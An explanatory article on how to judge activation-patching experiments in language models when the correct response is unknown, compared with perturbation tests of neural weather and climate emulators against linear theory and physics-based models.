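# How to judge activation interventions on language models when the correct response is unknown

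## What does an activation intervention test, and what would a correct response be?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network uses its internal quantities to turn input into output. One of its main tools is the activation intervention. A researcher runs a language model on a prompt, overwrites some of the numbers the model computes along the way, lets the computation continue, and compares the new output with the original. If the output changes, the overwritten numbers matter for the task. Researchers often also claim that those numbers encode a particular variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

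Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that such claims can meet the highest standard of falsification because researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with weather or an economy. They can therefore intervene exactly, but to judge the result they still need to know what the output should have been, and for most experiments nobody can work that out independently of the model.

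### From prompt to next word

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and refines these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is any vector the model computes inside one layer at one token position. The residual stream is the running state at one position, which every layer adds to. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, vectors of 512 numbers and six layers.

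Two kinds of component write to that stream. An attention head brings in information from other positions: it computes a weight for each position it can see and adds up transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. In Pythia, the state $r$ at position $j$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$r_j^{\ell} = r_j^{\ell-1} + O_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell},$$

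where $O$ is the combined output of the attention heads and $m$ the output of the MLP layer. Attention is the only route between positions and it runs one way, so a position receives information from earlier tokens and never from later ones. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the vector at the final position into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the model converts them into probabilities for the next token.

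### One intervention, step by step

The prompt "The key next to the counter" calls for "is", and "The keys next to the counter" calls for "are". Both have six words and differ only in the second. Researchers build such pairs deliberately. In the agreement data in *Beyond Patching* (2026), the head noun changes between singular and plural, and every other token is identical. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement components in 29 languages. They kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token alone, and dropped prompts on which the model got the verb form wrong.

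In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that lets non-experts run these experiments, describes the procedure as two prompts and three passes through the model. In the first pass, the source run, the model processes "The keys next to the counter", and the researcher stores the activation at the second position after, say, layer 2. The model then processes "The key next to the counter" without intervention, which gives the baseline preference for "is". In the third pass, the base run, the model processes the singular prompt again, and the researcher overwrites the activation at the second position after layer 2 with the stored one. The later layers then process the noun position from the plural sentence together with the other positions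 from the singular one. If "are" now scores above "is", the copied activation was sufficient, in that context, to bring about the plural verb.

The model's architecture alone determines some outcomes. Copying the activation at "The" changes nothing at any layer, because that position comes before the noun and its activations are identical in the two runs. Copying the activation at the noun after the final layer cannot change the verb, because no attention head remains to carry it to the last position. Copying the noun's activation at an earlier layer can change the verb, but whether it does depends on what the model has learned.

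Ablation removes information, whereas patching swaps it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists the usual replacements for an activation: zeros, an average over many prompts, a value from a run on noisy input, or a value from a single other prompt. The last, called resampling, is mechanically the same operation as patching, and its usefulness depends on how well the other prompt matches. Zeroing the activation at "key" destroys the information that the word is singular, that it is a noun and that it refers to a key, so if the model then gets the verb wrong, the error may have little to do with number. A patch from "keys" changes the number but leaves most of the other information in place. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends matched prompts for this reason.

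A matched patch can still miss a component that the model depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed into C, which drives the output. Suppose C produces the plural verb only when A and B both signal "plural". Copying A from the plural run into the singular run doesn't change the verb, because B still signals "singular". Copying A from the singular run into the plural run removes the plural verb. If C needs only one of the two signals, the results are reversed. Whether A looks irrelevant or essential therefore depends on which run receives the patch, and predicting the result requires already knowing the circuit.

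### Causal variables and correlated artifacts

A causal variable is a quantity that the model computes from its input and then uses to produce its output. Subject number is one in the running example if the model derives "singular" from the noun "key" and its later scores for "is" and "are" depend on that derived quantity. A correlated artifact is a direction or component that tracks a variable, or moves the output when someone alters it, without carrying that variable in the model's normal computation. (A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an activation, and yields a single value for each activation.)

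A direction in a model's activations may take a high value on "keys", "dogs" and every other plural noun even though no later computation uses it. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, would recover grammatical number from that direction almost perfectly, but overwriting the direction would not change the verb. Another direction may turn "is" into "are" whenever a researcher increases it, even though it does not encode the subject's number in ordinary runs.

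Solinsky and Pakhomov studied singular and plural verb choice in Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a short list of "features" from a large learned dictionary. They searched for features whose strength separated singular from plural prompts, then overwrote them and measured the effect on verb choice. Only some of the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb.

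Solinsky and Pakhomov found the opposite failure in a feature they label 4:mlp:961. When they set it on the last token of prompts like "The man that the dog sees", where the next verb must agree with "man", it strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. In undisturbed runs, however, the feature's strength followed the number of the other noun, "dog". They concluded that the model does not use the feature for this kind of agreement. An experimenter who looked only at the intervention would have reported that the feature represents the subject's number. They now require a candidate feature to take one range of values in ordinary runs where the property holds and a separate range where it does not.

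Whether something counts as an artifact depends on the claim. Feature 4:mlp:961 is an artifact if the claim is that it carries the main subject's number, but it may well help the model predict the verb inside the clause, whose subject is "dog".

The gap between what researchers can read from an activation and what affects the output also appears in other tasks and models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports it in image models that count objects. Probes recovered the count accurately from object positions in the final layer, but patching those positions had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching object positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count from them.

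A feature that passes both tests may still compute something other than what its discoverer claims. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component computes), and point out that one intervention effect can fit several roles. Suppose the patch from "keys" produces "are". The copied activation may carry the number of the subject, the number of the first noun regardless of its grammatical function, or only the identity of the word "keys", from which a later layer derives the number. All three differ between the two prompts, so this pair cannot show which one the activation carries.

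### What a correct response would be

It would help to have a reference response, which is a prediction of what an intervention should do, made independently of the model being tested. Meteorologists have one for some experiments because linear theory predicts how the atmosphere responds to a small disturbance. For a language model, the only general way to learn exactly what a patched run produces is to run it, which is the experiment itself.

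The model's normal output on the source prompt can't always substitute for the unknown correct response. For example, the model prefers "are" by some margin after "The keys next to the counter", but a successful patch need not reproduce that margin. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why. They distinguish the total effect, which is how far the model's preference moves when the whole input changes, from the effect through one site, which is how far it moves when only the activation at that site changes. The two are certain to be equal when the site is a complete cut, which means everything the input contributes to the answer passes through it. All positions of one layer together form a complete cut, as does the last layer's output at the final position.

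A single position in one layer is usually not a cut, because information from the input can also reach the output through other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz show this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, using two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. After an early layer, copying the activation at only one of these words moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the activation at the other word still came from the base sentence.

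The prompts in the key example differ by only one word, so copying the noun's vector before the first layer is the same as editing the prompt, and the correct response is the total effect. A few layers later, the correct response may be different because attention heads may have copied the noun's number to other positions. In longer sentences, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a plural feature from the main subject on every token of the clause that followed it. A patch at the noun then replaces only one of several copies. The correct response could be anything from the full total effect to almost none of it, depending on how the model has distributed the information, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that patched outputs typically land somewhere between the two unpatched ones, which is useful to know but hardly narrows the range. Where the site is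 a complete cut, the prediction is exact, but it follows from the architecture and would hold for an untrained network too. Testing it can expose a bug in the patching code but can't show whether the model represents subject number.

The correct response is even less clear when an intervention replaces only one direction or feature within an activation. In sentences like "The man that the dog sees", Solinsky and Pakhomov took one feature of Pythia-70M's token embeddings and set its value on plural subjects to its value on the matching singular nouns. This moved the model's verb preference 64% of the way to its preference on the singular sentence. The reverse swap moved it 21% of the way to its preference on the plural sentence. They interpret such imbalances as a sign that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. This is plausible, and it agrees with their finding that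 almost all the number features in three models were plural ones. But the 21% might also mean that this feature is only part of how the model marks plurals, since they found seven others with similar effects in the same sentences. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, one such swap moved the preference 110% of the way, further than changing the noun itself. Without a reference response, it is hard to say which of these percentages would be correct for a genuine variable for grammatical number.

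Grammar partly determines what a correct response would be. A plural subject should favour "are" over "is" and "have" over "has", but should not affect which verb the sentence uses. Solinsky and Pakhomov built both expectations into their measure, which covers 367 verb pairs and discounts swaps that make a verb more or less likely in all its forms. Changing "counter" to "counters" should not affect a variable for the subject's number, but it could well affect one for the number of the nearest noun. Hu and colleagues recommend making predictions like these, stating beforehand which downstream quantities should change and which should stay roughly the same.

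These predictions give the direction of the expected effect and some effects that should be absent. They do not give the effect's size, partly because the rest of the network reacts to the intervention. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when an attention head is ablated, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A model also does not always follow the grammar. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gives the wrong form "shoots" a slightly higher probability than "shoot", though both are very improbable.

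Using a patch as evidence for a variable therefore requires assumptions. *Position* (2026), which audits causal claims in interpretability papers, lists three for activation patching: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway, and that the behavioural measure reflects the property of interest. It names two well-known patching papers that left such assumptions unstated.

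### Three questions that scores answer

Without a reference response, researchers score an intervention against something else. The simplest scores measure whether the output changed and by how much. Gidi and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time and recorded how much the logits shifted towards the verb form that fits the source prompt. Logit difference is a score of this kind, and it is usually compared with its values in the two unpatched runs.

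Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often a patched network gives the output that a hypothesized algorithm gives after the same swap. The researcher writes the algorithm as a high-level causal model, which is a small program with named variables. For agreement, the program might store the subject's number and use it to choose the verb. The expected output comes from the hypothesis under test, so it is not an independent prediction. For a program this simple, it is also just the verb that fits the source prompt.

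Faithfulness and completeness are properties of a circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out the task. Faithfulness is whether the circuit alone is enough to produce the behaviour. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) tests this by keeping the circuit's activations from the prompt of interest and replacing all others with activations from a contrasting prompt. The resulting behaviour is compared with that of the intact model. Completeness concerns what the circuit leaves out. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) divides intervention scores into those that measure the effect of components and those that test a simplified explanation of the network. It places completeness tests near the boundary because they can support either kind of claim, depending on the reported score.

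## What does agreement with linear theory show about a weather model?

Neural networks now forecast the weather about as well as the physics-based models that government centres run. Most of them contain no equations of motion and learn from records of past weather, so it is unclear whether they have learned how air moves or only which weather patterns tend to follow others. A researcher who perturbs such a network faces much the same problem as one who patches a language model, but can sometimes calculate beforehand what the perturbation should do.

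### Deriving the response from the equations of motion

Let the vector $x$ hold the state of the atmosphere, which means the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every grid point. The equations of motion give its rate of change, $dx/dt = F(x)$. To linearise them, a meteorologist chooses a base state $\bar{x}$ that does not change by itself, so that $F(\bar{x}) = 0$, and writes the actual state as $\bar{x} + x'$. While the departure $x'$ is small, terms that multiply one part of it by another are negligible, and $F$ reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix $L$, the derivative of $F$ at the base state. Adding a small steady forcing $f$, such as weak heating over one region, gives

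$$\frac{dx'}{dt} = Lx' + f.$$

If small departures from the base state die away when left alone, $x'$ stops changing once the two terms cancel. The steady response is then

$$x' = -L^{-1}f.$$

For example, if the only variable is a temperature anomaly that fades at a rate of 0.2 per day, then $L = -0.2$, and steady heating of 0.1 K per day eventually warms the air by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 K.

The formula allows four checks on a model. The response should have the predicted pattern across the map and the predicted sign. It should scale with the forcing, so that doubling $f$ doubles $x'$, and it should be additive, so that two forcings together produce the sum of their separate responses. Scaling and additivity are weak evidence about the model's physics, because almost any smooth function has both properties if the forcing is small enough. They mainly confirm that the theory applies to a forcing of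 that size. Pattern and sign depend on $L$, so a network with the wrong physics is likely to get them wrong.

### Two classical predictions

The Matsuno-Gill response, named after papers by Matsuno (1966) and Gill (1980), is the standard linear solution for steady heating near the equator. Kelvin waves travel eastward along the equator and set up winds that blow along it towards the heating. Rossby waves travel westward and create a low-pressure cyclonic circulation on each side of the equator, near the western end of the heating.

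Gill's solution includes a damping term to keep the response finite, which he assumed for convenience rather than derived from physics. *A multiscale theory of convective momentum transport in the tropical atmosphere* (2026) derives such a term from how tropical convection carries momentum up and down. Damping is part of $L$, so changing its value changes how strong the predicted response is and how far it extends. The predicted pattern is therefore more reliable than the predicted amplitude.

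Geostrophic adjustment is the atmosphere's response to an initial disturbance with no continuing forcing. Away from the equator, large-scale wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the Coriolis force, an effect of the Earth's rotation, balances the push from high pressure to low. If an area of low pressure appears in still air, the air first accelerates towards its centre. In the northern hemisphere, the Coriolis force then turns the wind to the right until it circles the low. The Earth's rotation determines how fast the wind turns, so theory predicts the timing of the turn as well as its direction.

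### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran both tests and two others on Pangu-Weather, a network whose developers trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017. They first needed a steady base state. A winter average is not steady in the network, which moves it by some amount $d\bar{x} = N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}$ in one step, where $N$ stands for the network. They subtracted that drift at every step:

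$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - d\bar{x} + f.$$

Without a perturbation, the state now stays at $\bar{x}$ indefinitely, so any change comes from the perturbation. Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevents it.

The heating test added 0.1 K per day to the air over a broad region around Indonesia, from the surface up to about 12 km. After 20 days the low-level winds resembled the Matsuno-Gill pattern, converging along the equator towards the western end of the heating, with a cyclonic circulation on either side. Waves also spread into both hemispheres and were stronger in the northern one, where it was winter, in line with earlier studies of tropical heating. The experiment used only one heating rate, so it did not test scaling or additivity. The waves also grew from day 5 to day 20, when they changed the height of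 the 500 hPa pressure surface by more than 100 metres, whereas $-L^{-1}f$ describes a response that has stopped growing.

The adjustment test began with a 100-metre dip in the same pressure surface over the North Pacific, with no matching change in wind or temperature. After one hour the air was moving into the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew nearly parallel to the pressure contours. The dip had shrunk to 58 metres as its energy went into the wind. Hakim and Masanam compare the wind's turning to that of a Foucault pendulum, which takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn at that latitude. When they placed the low on the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the wind turned more slowly. A network that had learned one fixed sequence for every low would have turned the wind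 at the same rate in both places.

The other two experiments tested storms. A disturbance in the winter jet stream over the western Pacific produced a surface cyclone within two days and a train of waves that reached North America by day four, much as observations and earlier models suggest. In the fourth experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed lows of different strengths in the subtropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones rapidly became hurricanes. A strong low in air without water vapour decayed. Forecasters expect hurricanes to need moist air and a strong enough initial low, but linear theory can't serve as the reference here because it predicts a response proportional to the initial low's strength, not a threshold.

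Hakim and Masanam describe the agreement in all four cases as qualitative, "if not quantitative". They compared the results with published studies, but gave no numerical score for the match and did not run a physics-based model for comparison. They conclude that Pangu-Weather encodes realistic physics. The results rule out their initial expectation of an instant global response and make simple pattern-matching less plausible, but they don't establish that the responses have the right size. One successful adjustment also doesn't establish how well the network handles balance in general. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, cite a 2024 study by Bonavita that found problems with geostrophic balance in several networks, including Pangu-Weather.

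### Running the same perturbation in a physics-based model

Later studies quantified the comparison, often by applying the same perturbation to a physics-based model. Several used the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), a network that simulates the atmosphere for decades at a time given the sea-surface temperature.

Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, tested a version of the emulator trained on reconstructed past weather. They warmed and cooled 109 patches of the surface by up to 2 K, one patch at a time, and recorded how the planet's energy balance at the top of the atmosphere changed. If responses are additive, the resulting sensitivity map predicts the effect of any pattern of warming. The map broadly resembled the average from five physics-based models, but with weaker local effects. However, the team's reconstruction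 of the historical record from this map missed the expected downward trend. They point out that nobody knows the true map, so a mismatch with the physics-based models does not by itself show that the emulator is wrong.

Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, removed that ambiguity by training ACE on the output of one physics-based model, EAMv3, and running the same patch experiments in both. An emulator of EAMv3 should respond as EAMv3 does, so the correct response is known. Most broad features of the responses matched. But for one of the three patches they examined closely, the emulator's change in the global energy balance was off by 0.4 watts per square metre, which is a large error given that none of the three patches changed the balance by as much as 0.5.

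The same study shows that an approximately linear response can still be wrong. In the tropics, warm and cold patches had roughly opposite effects in both models, as linear theory requires. But warming a band of the eastern tropical Pacific, where the emulator's response was approximately linear, increased the planet's net energy intake in the emulator and not in EAMv3. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few different patterns of sea-surface temperature.

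A conservation law can sometimes replace the second model. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) heats the air in an ACE emulator and compares the change in precipitation with the change implied by the energy budget. The predicted change is a range, because water vapour releases more heat when it turns to ice than when it turns to liquid.

Chen and colleagues tested NeuralGCM, a hybrid in which a conventional solver handles the equations of motion and a network supplies the rest. They compared its maps with observations and physics-based models. It reproduced the distant effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, but captured their departures from linearity less accurately. Under uniform ocean warming of up to 4 K, its global temperature and precipitation changed much as in the physics-based models, but its upper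 atmosphere responded differently. Natural variations in sea-surface temperature rarely exceed 2 K, so the larger warmings lie outside the training data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of several AI climate models, found that the models differed far more in their responses to warmings of 2 K and 4 K than in their simulations of the period they were trained and tested on. Agreement on familiar conditions is therefore a poor guide to how models respond to large perturbations.

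In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) used FuXi, a neural network weather model, to find disturbances that they then tested in WRF, a physics-based regional model. For each of 12 Pacific cyclones, they searched for the initial disturbance of a given size that would most change FuXi's forecast around the storm five days later. Because FuXi is a neural network, they could compute directly how each small change to the starting wind and temperature affected the forecast, and they improved the disturbance over 200 rounds. They then added it to WRF's starting state. In both models, it changed the forecast more than random disturbances of the same size and more than errors left over from an earlier forecast. For Typhoon Chanthu, it shifted the five-day track by more than 1,400 km in both models.

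FuXi's disturbance also grew faster in WRF than the alternatives Pu and colleagues tried. This is good evidence that the two models share a real sensitivity, because a disturbance that exploited a quirk of FuXi should have had no special effect in WRF. The result doesn't test linear theory. The linear approximation breaks down well before five days, so Pu and colleagues searched for nonlinear growth instead. They also did not search for the most damaging disturbance in WRF itself, so they can't say that FuXi's was the fastest-growing one possible there.

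### Predicting the response from unforced variability

Deriving $L$ requires the equations of motion. Statistical linear response theory works from a long record of the system left alone. Its central result is the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which says that a system recovers from a small push, on average, as it recovers from its own spontaneous fluctuations. In *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (2025), Falasca proposes this theory as a test of emulators. The quantity to predict is the impulse response $R_{kj}(t)$, the average change in variable $k$ at time $t$ per unit of a small push to variable $j$ at time 0. The theorem gives it as

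$$R_{kj}(t) = -\left\langle x_k(t)\,\frac{\partial \ln \rho(x)}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{x(0)}\right\rangle,$$

where $\rho$ is the probability density of the system's states in the unforced record and the brackets denote an average. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, this simplifies to

$$R(t) = C(t)\,C(0)^{-1}.$$

Here $C(t)$ is the matrix of covariances between the variables at one time and the variables a time $t$ later. Multiplying by $C(0)^{-1}$ corrects for correlations between variables at the same moment. *Understanding causation via correlations and linear response theory* (Baldovin, Cecconi and Vulpiani, 2020) shows that the simpler formula is exact for linear systems and remains a useful approximation for mildly nonlinear ones.

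In a linear system the two approaches agree, because adding up the impulse response over all later times gives $-L^{-1}$, but they rest on different assumptions. Linearisation assumes known equations, a steady and stable base state, and a small disturbance. The theorem also assumes a small disturbance, but instead of equations it requires a long record whose statistics do not drift. It also assumes that the system is Markovian in the measured variables, meaning that their future depends on the past only through their present values. An unmeasured influence can violate this assumption. In a chaotic system, a single perturbed run soon diverges from the unperturbed run for reasons that have little to do with the push, so the theorem predicts an average over many runs.

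Falasca tested emulators on a system of three interacting variables that he could perturb directly, so he knew the correct response. A neural emulator given all three variables reproduced both the unforced statistics and the responses to small pushes. He then made one variable much slower than the others and trained emulators on that variable alone. The better emulator matched the variable's distribution well, but its response to a push faded too slowly. Another emulator, with a simpler treatment of randomness, had almost the same average response but did not reproduce the change in spread around the average. A test of the average alone would have rated the two equally. Averaging the data over short time windows, which smoothed out the hidden fast variables, brought the better emulator's response much closer to the correct one.

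### A hidden driver

A smaller example shows how a missing variable can produce a convincing but false response. Suppose a hidden quantity $z$ drives two visible quantities, $a$ and $b$:

$$z(t+1) = 0.9\,z(t) + \text{noise}, \qquad a(t+1) = z(t), \qquad b(t+1) = 0.5\,z(t).$$

The noise is independent from step to step. In these equations, $a$ does not affect $b$. If someone intervenes to raise $a$ by 1, the next value of $b$ still depends on $z$, which has not changed, so the true response of $b$ is 0.

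Suppose we now train an emulator to predict the next value of $b$ from the current value of $a$. The current $a$ equals the previous $z$, the current $z$ is on average 0.9 times the previous $z$, and the next $b$ is half the current $z$. The best prediction is therefore $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ times $a$, which accounts for 81% of the variance in $b$. Raising $a$ by 1 in the emulator raises its prediction of $b$ by 0.45.

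The emulator passes the scaling and additivity checks perfectly because it is a linear function. The fluctuation-dissipation formula does not reveal the error either if $z$ is missing from the record. With $a$ as the only predictor, it divides the covariance of $a$ with the next $b$ by the variance of $a$, which again gives 0.45. The supposed reference response and the emulator agree because both rely on the same correlation. Adding earlier values of $a$ doesn't help, since they add no information about the current $z$ once the latest $a$ is known. With $z$ in the record, the formula correctly gives 0 for the effect of $a$ on $b$. When Baldovin and colleagues hid the common driver in a similar system, the formula also gave the wrong response, and including past values of the visible variables did not correct it.

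A theory that supplied the equations would also predict 0 and reveal the emulator's error, but only if someone tested a push to $a$. A model that passes a test with one forcing may still respond wrongly to another, as the uneven results across Wu and colleagues' patches illustrate. Where linear theory is accurate, agreement with it is necessary but not sufficient for a weather model to be correct.

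### Physical fields and activations

All these perturbations act on physical quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure, and physicists knew the equations that connect those quantities long before anyone trained a weather network. Hakim and Masanam did not alter the activations inside Pangu-Weather, which have no such equations. Even their steady heating was a change to the network's output, which then became its next input.

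Different internal computations can produce the same correct response to a physical field. One network might work out the strength of the Coriolis force at each latitude and use it to turn the wind, while another might store how winds typically turn in each region. If both turn the wind at the right rate, the adjustment test can't distinguish them, and it can't show that any particular activation represents the Coriolis force.

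For a patched language model, the only equation available is the network's own derivative, which can help show whether a measured effect is larger than the network itself produces, but not what the effect should be. Hakim and Masanam write down such a derivative for Pangu-Weather to explain their set-up, but they judge the network's behaviour against atmospheric research. The perturbations also differ in size. Falasca changes a variable by one hundredth of its standard deviation to stay within the linear range, while activation patching may replace an entire vector. Language-model researchers also can't easily copy what Pu and colleagues did with WRF, because temperature means the same thing in both weather models, whereas the numbers in one language model's activations have no fixed counterpart in another's.

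Researchers in the two fields also ask different questions. In the hidden-driver example, 0.45 is wrong as a description of the system but correct as a description of the emulator, which does compute $b$ from $a$. Interpretability researchers want to know how the network works, so facts about the outside world can't settle whether their result is right. If a language model matches its verb to the nearest noun, a finding that it does so is correct, even though the rule is grammatically wrong.

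## What does a change in logit difference show?

Most patching experiments report how far the patch moved the model's preference between two answers. Researchers usually measure that preference as a logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one answer token minus its raw score for another. In the agreement example it is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{are}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{is}),$$

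and it is positive when the model prefers the plural verb. It also equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged.

### From a difference to a percentage

Suppose the logit difference is −2 on "The key next to the counter" and 3 on "The keys next to the counter". A researcher copies the noun's activation from the plural run into the singular one, and the logit difference rises to 1. To compare this rise of 3 with results on other prompts, researchers divide it by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

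$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{source}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = 0.60.$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means it reproduced the source run's preference. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules in their prompts, uses the same formula.

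The normalised score is unstable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts. If the unpatched values were 0.1 and 0.3, the denominator would be 0.2, and a meaningless shift of that size would count as full recovery. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) therefore drops pairs with a small denominator, which left 229 of 256 pairs on one task.

A recovery of 0.60 also doesn't mean that the patch produced 60% of the correct response. Recovery divides the patch's effect by the total effect, which is certain to equal the correct response only if the site is a complete cut.

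### Why probabilities give a different answer

If "is" and "are" were the only possible answers, the probability of "are" would be $1/(1+e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$. The base, source and patched runs would then have probabilities of 0.119, 0.953 and 0.731, and the same patch would recover

$$\frac{0.731-0.119}{0.953-0.119} = 0.73.$$

The two measures differ because probability rises steeply with logit difference near 50% and flattens out near 0% and 100%. Raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability of "are", while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 7. The patch crossed the steep part of the curve, and most of the remaining gap lies on the flatter part.

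Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because, apart from a normalisation step, it is a linear function of the residual stream, so the components' contributions add up. A component that always adds 1 to the logit difference therefore scores about 1 whatever the other components contribute. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Subtracting the logits also cancels the effect of any component that raises both verbs equally. *Beyond Patching* reports the probability difference as well, partly because raw logits can mislead when the total probability on the candidate answers differs greatly between two prompts.

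The choice of measure can change which part of a model looks important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Earlier work had located factual recall at the subject's last token. They paired prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". While the model processed the second prompt, they replaced its MLP outputs with those from the first, five adjacent layers at a time. Summed over all layers, the effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead of replacing it, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last subject token had the larger effect in probability but the smaller one in logit difference.

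Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda show this on indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier mapped a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, including three Name Mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and two Negative Name Mover heads, which make that name less likely. In the corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Patching one of the negative heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. The logit difference can keep falling even when the probability is near zero, and both negative heads stood out when Zhang and Nanda used it instead.

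### A damaged model can score well

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can show partial recovery when a patch has only damaged the computation. Suppose the damage is so severe that every token gets the same logit. The logit difference is then 0, and in the example above the recovery is (0 − (−2))/5 = 0.40, although the patch transmitted nothing about number. If the researcher patches from the singular run into the plural one, the same damage gives a recovery of 0.60, as high as that of the apparently successful patch.

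Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives and advise checking the score of each answer separately. If "is" has become less likely but "are" has not become more likely, the patch has probably only done damage. *Test, then Route* guards against this in its other measure, which records whether the answer flips, by counting a flip only if the two candidate answers together keep a probability of at least 0.30. If all 50,304 tokens in Pythia-70M's vocabulary were equally likely, the two answers together would have a probability of about 0.00004.

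### Noising and denoising

Many experiments use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the activation it replaced was necessary for the behaviour.

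An activation can be sufficient to restore an answer even when other activations are also necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize" because its clean activation already reflects the earlier computation. Denoising only the head does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Noising either one destroys the answer. Denoising therefore identifies a component through which all the relevant information passes, while noising identifies each component in the sequence. When two components do the same job, as in the version of the toy circuit that needs only one signal, each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

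For a pair like "key" and "keys", neither prompt is naturally the corrupted one. Copying the plural activation into the singular run denoises "are" and noises "is". The same is true of the 160 prompt pairs contrasting short-term and long-term choices in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). The paper treats results from the two patching directions as separate findings about the two answers, rather than combining them into a claim that one circuit is both necessary and sufficient.

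### Splitting the effect into two parts

Noising and denoising give different numbers whenever a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, make this exact. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, $M$ the component and $Y$ the logit difference. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is then the result of running the clean prompt with the component's activation from the corrupted run. A full comparison needs four runs, here with invented values:

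| | Component's activation from the clean run | Component's activation from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | $Y(a) = 4$ | $Y(a, M(a')) = 1$ |
| Corrupted prompt | $Y(a', M(a)) = -3$ | $Y(a') = -4$ |

Noising compares the two runs on the clean prompt and measures the natural indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = 4 - 1 = 3.$$

Denoising compares the two runs on the corrupted prompt and measures the pure indirect effect:

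$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') = -3 - (-4) = 1.$$

The gap between them is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = 4 + 3 - 1 - 4 = 2.$$

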